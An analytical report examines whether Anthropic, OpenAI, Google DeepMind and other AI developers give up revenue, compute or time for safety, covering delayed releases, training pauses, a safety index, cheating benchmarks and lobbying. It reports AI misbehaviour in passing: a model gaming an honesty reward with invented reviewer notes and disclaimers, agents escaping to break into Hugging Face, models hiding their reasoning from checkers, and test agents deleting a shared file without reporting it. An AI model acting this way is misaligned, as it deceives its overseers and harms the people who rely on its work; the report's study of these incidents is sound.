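Anthropic delayed Mythos, its most capable line of models, for longer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 21 post on X in which Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month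 model lead".

The wait was somewhat shorter than four months, because Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview during February and any developer needs some time to test a finished model. Anthropic discarded three days of that training after the model showed signs of cheating. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

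Even two months without general sales of its best model is a real loss for a company whose income depends on new releases. Later sales cannot fully make up for it, because Mythos had less competition during those months. By October, Constantin reports, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its power, as critics have complained since 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model built by a team that Amodei led. But publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the length of the wait, because a few days of headlines would have been enough. A shortage of chips could explain the length, since a very large model is expensive to run and a company without enough chips gives up little revenue by limiting its customers. Anthropic said it wanted to let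 defenders fix flaws before attackers could find them, which explains its choice of partners better than publicity or a chip shortage does. The plan didn't entirely work, because an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

Shortly after the June release, the US government took Fable offline over a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. *AI #173* reported that the shutdown had lasted seven days and argued that the fix the administration wanted was impossible, because writing secure code requires knowing how to attack it. The shutdown presumably cost Anthropic sales, but the company didn't choose it, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic is sincere about safety.

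Most of Anthropic's other sacrifices are harder to estimate in dollars. Turning away companies under Chinese control lost it customers but also kept its technology further from competitors. Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are and that rivals mention it in their sales pitches, so the safeguards plausibly lose Anthropic some business. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left contractors' conversations with its models unfiltered for 11 months, until April 2026.

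Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives Anthropic some credit but thinks its record is mixed. In his view, the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decisions forced by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Releases after the September essay

Anthropic kept releasing models after Amodei first called for pacing. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and on November 9 the company released Fable 5.2 to the public and its most powerful model, Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

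Three weeks later, Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. He wrote that such precautions had led to "costly delays", Scripps News reports. But a hold on releases costs a company relatively little just after it has updated its best products. The hold will cost Anthropic more as competitors catch up, and the company could lift it at any time by deciding that its misuse detection was good enough. If Anthropic keeps the hold after Google or OpenAI releases a better model, that will be much stronger evidence that it is willing to give up revenue for safety.

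### OpenAI's paused training

OpenAI began delaying work after the break-in at Hugging Face. It stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no restart date.

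OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the pause was only partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and August was a record month for experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI.

Much of this was hardly voluntary. OpenAI had to find out how its agents had escaped, and carrying on as before would have looked terrible in any later lawsuit. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is only partly convincing, since the first restrictions came immediately after the breach.

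OpenAI's second reason was that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI kept many jobs involving Astra on hold until it could move them to more secure systems.

Two details suggest that OpenAI did more than clean up after the Hugging Face incident. It reported that the model involved was a research model it had never meant to release, yet the two-week pause covered models meant for customers. The company also moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new secure systems first, giving safety work priority when secure computing was scarce. Two years earlier, the Superalignment team had routinely failed to get the chips it requested. If OpenAI's account is accurate, this is a small example of a company reallocating resources to safety.

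OpenAI's hold on its largest run is the best evidence of a delay for safety. The company wanted more proof of alignment before starting the run, as pacing requires, and was still waiting four weeks after the breach. The value of this evidence depends on when the run started and what OpenAI had learned by then. OpenAI soon gave at least some outsiders access to Astra itself, since a public index was ranking a model called GPT-6 Astra by the end of November.

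Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its own July incidents. Most of that training had resumed by then.

Anthropic had also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. Stopping them was reasonable because Claude models had broken into real systems during the tests. But such pauses temporarily reduce evaluation, so not every pause should count as a gain for safety.

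### OpenAI's postponed share offering

Citing safety concerns, Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would put off going public until 2027. The delay looks expensive, especially since Anthropic raised $81 billion from its own public offering two months later.

The timing suggests OpenAI had another reason to delay selling shares. WYSO reports that more than 15 states had opened investigations into the company over the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Josh Hawley announced his own in the same week as the interview. A company selling shares has to tell investors about its legal troubles, which would have been a good reason to wait even if Altman had no worries about superintelligence.

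OpenAI can also easily reverse its decision to postpone selling shares to the public. It can sell them later, perhaps at a higher price, and raise money privately until then. Postponing the sale doesn't give a safety team any chips or staff. It may help safety indirectly, because a company without public shareholders is under less pressure to release something every quarter, but only until the offering goes ahead.

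### Models kept for internal use

Withholding a model from customers protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it doesn't necessarily slow AI development, because the company's own researchers can keep using the model. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) identifies this model as Model 2, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic had no plans to sell it.

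The same risk report described extensive use of Anthropic's most capable models for research and engineering inside the company, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A company can therefore give up revenue from a model and still use it to gain an advantage over competitors. It can also get publicity from an unreleased model, as Anthropic did in November when one of its mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude.

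On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. The main worries were that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat and that the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy the people checking it.

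Some of these insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One compromise under consideration, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, was to offer the models' abilities through scientific, mathematical and business applications instead of releasing the models in full. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

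Two dozen anonymous people can't represent thousands of employees, and the most worried were probably the most willing to talk. But their account fits what the companies have disclosed about their own models. It also makes some of the restraint look less voluntary. If a company can't control a model in internal tests, selling it to millions of people could ruin the company, so withholding it may just be good business sense.

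OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Both statements leave each company to decide whether to slow down. Six days later Amodei announced the hold on new releases and the six-week delay. The delay can't have been a response to the article, because Anthropic had already told investors about it in October.

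Anthropic also told Axios, correctly, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The agents that attacked Hugging Face are the obvious example. So a company shouldn't get too much credit for withholding a model that its own researchers use every day. It would give up much more by keeping the model out of capabilities research as well. Anthropic has committed to do that for 14 days, whereas it kept Mythos from most customers for months.

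## Do companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI show the same shift?

Most of the published figures on chips, staff and delays concern Anthropic and OpenAI. Other companies also train models at or near the frontier, and some of their leaders made similar statements in September. Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei's plan. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, warned that capabilities must not get ahead of safety. He thought Amodei's idea of slowing down was worth considering, though the industry would have to discuss how to do it, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. None of these statements required a company to move resources.

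### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of the companies. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, mostly from public documents such as safety policies, research papers and the test results companies publish with new models. They also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and xAI (now SpaceXAI) did not answer.

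Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
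|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
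| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute lists OpenAI's overall grade as C+ in one place, but a C fits the cut-offs it used for the other companies. Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Only Meta's grade rose, taking it from sixth place to fourth, after it published a fuller safety framework and ran more evaluations. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh, and Mistral came last. xAI's F for current harms came with criticism of its chatbot Grok for producing sexualised images of people, including minors. The changes in rank look bigger than they are because four companies, including Meta and xAI, had a D in the previous edition. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents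 and military use, so some grades may have moved without any change in the company's behaviour.

The index is weak evidence about effort. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves, and that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that publishes little. It asked companies how many of their technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, which got a D- overall, gave a number. It reported "10+" and described their job as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't give their sizes.

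Companies could fairly object to some of the indicators, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could do excellent safety work and still fail both.

Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, has made a broader objection, though not about the index. In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he argued against firm safety commitments because the best methods keep changing. A few years earlier, many researchers had wanted to train models on more AI safety papers so that the models could help with the research. Many now want to remove such papers from the training data, partly because a badly behaved model could learn from them how to evade its safeguards. A company that had promised to include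 the papers would have been committed to a bad idea.

This is a good argument against promising to use a particular technique, but a weaker one against promising to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. The index's reviewers most wanted companies to keep pledges of the second kind, and they found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned them.

The index's evidence ends seven weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't show how any company responded. The next edition could show that, at least for published policies and testing.

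### Google DeepMind

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a change in the work of Shah's team, the main group at DeepMind working on technical ways to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The team used to avoid work that was a current priority for Gemini, Google's main AI model, because it expected such work to help little against future dangers. It now tries to get more of its research into Gemini. It helped add probes to the model (small programs that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse) and worked with Google's security staff to monitor the agents that Google uses internally.

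This change began before the summer's incidents, and it doesn't show whether safety gets a larger share of Google's resources. Shah and Farquhar write that work on severe risks has spread from their own team to many others across Google, which suggests growth, but they give no headcount or compute figures. A companion post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), tells applicants that the team has "significant leadership support" and "substantial amounts of compute". Crawford and Sobel's model predicts adjectives like these. The claims deserve slightly more weight in a job advertisement than in a speech, because anyone who takes the job will soon find out whether they are true.

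The team may need people more than compute. An earlier recruitment post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, called people "by far our biggest resource bottleneck". Shah told Wiblin that Gemini also has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, following instructions and speaking many languages, and that a safety change can unexpectedly spoil one of the others. Google can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, however many good ideas its researchers have. If this is right, the number of safety changes that reached the finished model would measure Google's effort better than the share of its chips used for safety. It would also show how often the company accepted some loss of speed or quality for the sake of safety.

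The clearest staff figure for Google comes from DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). It reported in late August that Google was moving a team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. According to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), the team assesses the risks of Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. It seems to be separate from Shah's team.

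Moving 90 people between departments doesn't add any testers. DIGITIMES reported fears inside the company that the team would lose some independence and get worse at spotting dangers in new models. Taking testers out of the division that wants to release the model has some merit, but a lobbying department has its own reasons to prefer a reassuring result. Much depends on whether the team can still delay a release. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had already found it unclear who at DeepMind could stop one without top executives' agreement.

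Google told the institute that it pays the outside experts who test its models before release, and that the payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. It didn't state the amount. Google publishes its own summary of their findings and makes the final decision on what to include. METR has much better terms at Anthropic, though Google and Meta both took part in METR's pilot study.

In September DeepMind also opened the DeepMind Institute, which will study how to introduce AI with the full range of human mental abilities and how it would affect society. Legg, Hassabis and Google executive James Manyika lead it. In one of its first essays, Shah and Anca Dragan criticised OpenAI because the reasoning of its Astra model had become harder to follow. They also suggested that regulation could help keep models' reasoning readable, and such a rule would apply to Google too.

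Hassabis's speeches may have become weaker evidence of what Google will do. He changed roles in August, when DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, became the division's senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). By September, 凤凰网 was describing Hassabis as DeepMind's chairman. He wants an international standards body, but as chairman he may not decide how many chips the safety researchers get.

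Two of those researchers left around the same time. DNA India's *AI can kill us all* reports that Bilal Chughtai resigned from DeepMind and called on companies to slow down, while Josh Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI to join METR. Engels's move added a little to verification because METR, an outside evaluator, is short of researchers, but it also shrank DeepMind's safety team.

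### Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Mistral

Meta has expanded its framework and its testing, and it offers rewards to people who report flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after it reshuffled its leaders. They also noted that the framework gives Meta's board no power over releases, and that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. Meta's changes are evidence that it evaluates its models more than it used to, but they don't show whether safety's share of the budget grew.

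The gap between public statements and evidence of safety work is wider at SpaceXAI. Musk backed Amodei's plan and supported a California AI safety bill that many in the industry opposed. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, which had answered the institute's previous surveys but not this one. The company may have a team that public documents don't mention, so this isn't proof of neglect. The reviewers' criticism of the company's published framework is stronger evidence, because they could read the framework itself. It sets thresholds for dangerous abilities but doesn't require any change to a release when a model crosses one.

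Microsoft is not among the nine companies in the index. It has a published safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and it did fairly well in the study of the White House commitments, but neither fact shows how it divides its resources.

Mistral has no published framework, and according to the institute, its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Its F may be a fair grade for its safety practices, but those practices match what its leaders say more closely than at some companies with higher grades.

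### Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a safety framework, but this is less informative than it would be for an American company. Chinese rules require developers to file details of their algorithms with the authorities, assess security before release and label AI-made content. Some violations can cost a company up to 5% of its turnover. A developer in China may therefore do a lot of safety testing for regulators and have little reason to publish a voluntary policy.

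The institute found no binding national rules in China that specifically cover the most severe risks, such as loss of control, so complying with the law doesn't ensure that a company addresses them. Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping highly capable AI under control but hadn't published it because the field was changing quickly, so outsiders can't assess the plan.

Some testing happens outside the companies. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia AI launched a platform in China that tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide, including DeepSeek. The platform gives the public more information about Chinese models, whether or not their developers put more effort into safety.

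### How often the models cheat

Another way to compare companies that publish little about themselves is to test their finished models. In early December, the security startup Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each agent is tested in 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each version. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

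| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, but this may not mean that these two companies work hardest on safety. One Google model cheated in 8% of runs and another in almost 63%. That difference must come from something that varies between Google's models, such as their training or general ability, and the same factors could explain much of the difference between companies.

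The ranking also changes with the test. In October, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a test of cheating called CheatBench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek both scored 75% and Grok scored 78% (IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*). Any OpenAI model on CheatBench therefore did worse than Meta's, but OpenAI took the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking. OpenAI released a newer model between the two tests, which may partly explain the difference. On another Gray Swan test, two Google models came first. Attackers who hid instructions in material an agent was reading took control of these models about 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an Nvidia model (iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

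Even a perfect test of cheating would be only indirect evidence of effort. Models often learn to cheat during training, as Gray Swan explains in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A developer can reduce cheating by repairing its training tasks, as Anthropic did in April, and it has a commercial reason to do so because customers don't want agents that fake their work. A more capable model may also cheat less because it can do more tasks honestly. A company can also improve its models with a competitor's published method, without doing much research of its own. Conversely, a company could spend heavily on studying the dangers of future models without changing its score on the test.

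Gray Swan has ties to companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its customers, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* reports that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. The company says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also developed some benchmarks with Nvidia and still published Nvidia's very poor result, which is somewhat reassuring. The tracker may become more useful over time, because steady improvement across several generations of one company's models would be harder to attribute to luck.

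### The "race to the top"

If the other companies eventually copy Anthropic and OpenAI, it matters less that they haven't yet shown the same shift. Amodei expects them to do so through what he calls the Race to the Top, in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure leads the others to adopt it. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

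The theory is plausible, since researchers are scarce and companies compete for them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes pay packages like those of professional athletes. Google would therefore have reason to adopt anything that helps keep its researchers. But a rival's enormous pay offer is also a reason to leave, and an employee who wants to part on good terms may prefer to cite the new employer's safety policy instead. Amodei is describing his own recruits and defending his own strategy, and only the rival companies know why they changed their minds.

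Published safety policies support his theory best, because eleven other companies followed Anthropic's example. Recruits can't be the only reason, since 16 companies had promised governments in Seoul that they would write such policies. Anthropic also doesn't always lead. Shah and Farquhar write that Google was the first to add a section on misalignment to its policy, meaning the danger that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend.

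Embedded evaluators are a more recent example. Altman promised to match Amodei's offer the same day, too quickly for recruits to have had any influence. A public challenge from a competitor was probably enough. Kolter hopes Gray Swan's public rankings will also start a race to the top, and they may work better than recruits because everyone can see them.

One of the institute's reviewers argued that Anthropic undermined safety frameworks across the industry when it dropped its promise to pause. The index doesn't establish who copied whom, and Google and Meta may have had their own reasons for weakening their pledges. But if rivals imitate Anthropic's good practices as readily as Amodei believes, its retreats probably influence them too. So far, the companies have mainly copied policies and promises. Copying transfers of staff or delays to training would be stronger evidence of a shift, because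 these take people or time away from capabilities work.

### The industry's total

Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI together have 40% of the industry's research compute and use 6% of it for safety, while everyone else uses 2%. Safety then gets 3.6% of the whole industry's research compute. If the two companies double their safety share to 12%, the industry's rises to 6% with no change elsewhere. But if the other companies grow faster, so that Anthropic and OpenAI have only 25% of the compute, the industry's safety share falls back to 4.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a shift at two large companies can change the total considerably, and that much of the gain could disappear if the companies that didn't shift grow faster.

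The industry's total effort matters most for research that anyone can use once it is published, though other companies would still need to spend staff time and computing power applying it to their own models. A company's oversight, however, covers only its own agents. Anthropic can screen every action its agents take, but a badly supervised agent at another company could still break into somebody's computers. The risk of such break-ins may depend more on the least careful developer with a sufficiently capable model than on the industry's average level of care.

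## Do the companies' commercial interests and lobbying fit what they call for?

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for rules that would cover the whole industry. A law could restrain the least careful developers, which their competitors have no power to do. Rules can also benefit established companies, which may welcome regulation that newcomers can't afford to follow, or a mild law that prevents a harsh one. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets the rules it wants at the public's expense. To judge whether the companies are seeking this, it helps to look at whom their proposals would bind and which politicians their money supports.

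### Who doubts the companies' motives

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argued after Amodei's November essay that if rules apply only to developers with large legal teams, those developers will write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The Chinese newspaper Global Times had made a similar argument about China in September, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold the country back through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

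Other critics point to money and elections. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites experts, analysts and former government evaluators who thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, weeks before the midterm elections and as both prepared to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the talk of existential risk distracted from present dangers, such as the military's use of AI to kill people. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

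The timing of Amodei's first pacing essay looks convenient for Anthropic. He published it on September 12, and the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, raising $81 billion. As with the announcement of Mythos, a warning of danger also advertises the product's power. But Amodei was asking the government to slow down the company whose shares those investors were about to buy, which seems unlikely to raise the share price. He had also asked for regulation in 2025, when there was no offering to promote, writing in The New York Times that a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws was "far too blunt an instrument" (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

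The second essay, with the stricter proposals, was Amodei's first major publication after the offering, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) notes, so it came too late to help sell those shares. Anthropic may want to sell more, so its interest in good press didn't end in November. The timing is therefore weak evidence either way.

### Interest and belief

Whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on who profits from the warning, just as fire is dangerous even though companies that sell fire doors profit from people's fear of it. Someone can also sincerely believe a warning and profit from it. Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest, partly because Amodei was calling for safety rules long before he had the power to impose any.

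Outsiders can't easily tell a sincere company from a self-interested one because both would make many of the same requests, but they should differ on some points. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for immunity from lawsuits, a ban on stricter state laws, and duties it already meets. One that mainly feared its own technology would accept rules that slow it down even when it is ahead, and would support politicians willing to impose them.

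### Small companies, open models and China

If the companies wanted to crush small rivals, they would ask for rules that apply to small rivals. The main American proposals mostly don't.

| Law or proposal | Who has to comply | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above a compute threshold, with more duties for the larger ones | Explain how they manage catastrophic risks; report serious incidents |
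| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Publish safety frameworks and risk reports; hire an independent evaluator |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan; undergo audits every six months |
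| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Any developer above a compute threshold, with two higher tiers for large and very large ones | From incident reports at the bottom to continuous outside assessment at the top |

The figures for Anthropic's framework come from The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A startup that builds video tools would almost certainly fall outside the framework. OpenAI proposed a similar limit three years earlier in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), asking that companies and open-source projects be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

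The FRONTIER Act would extend to the smallest companies. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, its bottom tier has no minimum revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would still have to meet basic transparency requirements. The top tier, with thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would include only about five companies. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, counts a developer together with its affiliates, so a large company couldn't get under the thresholds by splitting itself up.

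The capture argument is stronger for medium-sized developers. Much of the cost of complying, such as lawyers, auditors and secure buildings, doesn't grow in proportion to sales, so it takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A hypothetical cost of $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but about 0.06% for Anthropic at its pace in the first half of 2026.

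Some of the proposals would also be harder on companies that let anyone download their models. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Nobody can recall a model from thousands of private computers, so a careful regulator would have to be stricter with open models before release. That may be the right policy, but it would favour companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to models kept on their own servers.

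The requests that would most hurt competitors concern China. Amodei wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres, and act against distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers. These measures would do Anthropic little harm. They also fit Amodei's stated view that the US can be careful only while it is ahead. Because his commercial interest and his belief both support these requests, we can't tell from them which matters more.

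### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei's essay of November 30 lists five elements for federal legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the details:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.

2. A government agency or licensed third parties would test the models.

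3. Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has done and OpenAI has promised to do.

4. After training a more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.

5. The government could stop a company from training or using a model whose capabilities had passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

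The first three would mostly turn Anthropic's existing practice into law, so they would require little new from it but could require a lot from a less careful rival. Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports them but doubts they would constrain developers, because the major ones already test their models and a company that wanted to game a risk report probably could.

The other two are different. A waiting period restrains whichever companies have the best models for doing AI research, and METR estimates that AI was probably already responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A developer further behind would lose less, since its models help less with research. A leading company that only cared about staying ahead should want the opposite. A waiting period would also be a much greater burden on Anthropic than its own 14-day trial.

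Amodei's proposals have also become stricter since June. By November he wanted the government to be able to block a model's training as well as its release. Letting the government block training is a much bigger concession for a company that uses its best models internally before selling them.

Some people think the outline is still too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and Casar responded to the essay by saying "laws are better" than blog posts (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Democrats will take over Congress in January. A company that expects a law anyway has good reason to circulate a draft it can accept, and Amodei's outline would let Anthropic keep building frontier models, though he is open about opposing a pause.

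### Altman and Brockman's essay

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They also want developers to prove that their safeguards are good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the test would mainly be whether people can still monitor the model.

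In theory, this would bind OpenAI as much as any other company. But the essay gives no values for the thresholds, names no enforcer, and includes no request for Congress to pass a law, so each company could endorse it today without changing anything.

The essay does suggest a unit, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options, so lower is better. The result depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That is a serious weakness in a speed limit, because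 a company could make its models much more capable without much change in their perplexity.

OpenAI published its own perplexity scores over time and described them as competitively sensitive. Publishing them may have put it at some disadvantage, but the scores come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't check them.

### State laws and preemption

Before 2026, nearly all American law on frontier AI came from the states. California's SB 53 is fairly lenient. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, it sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in November 2025, would also have prohibited the release of "high-risk models" (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett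 (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois. Supporting SB 53 was not much of a sacrifice, because Anthropic already published most of what such a law would require. In his 2025 article, Amodei noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its responsible scaling policy, in effect one for the law and one "for real". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state bills that mirrored industry practice tended to become law while the strictest ones failed. Either industry influence or ordinary caution among legislators could explain that pattern.

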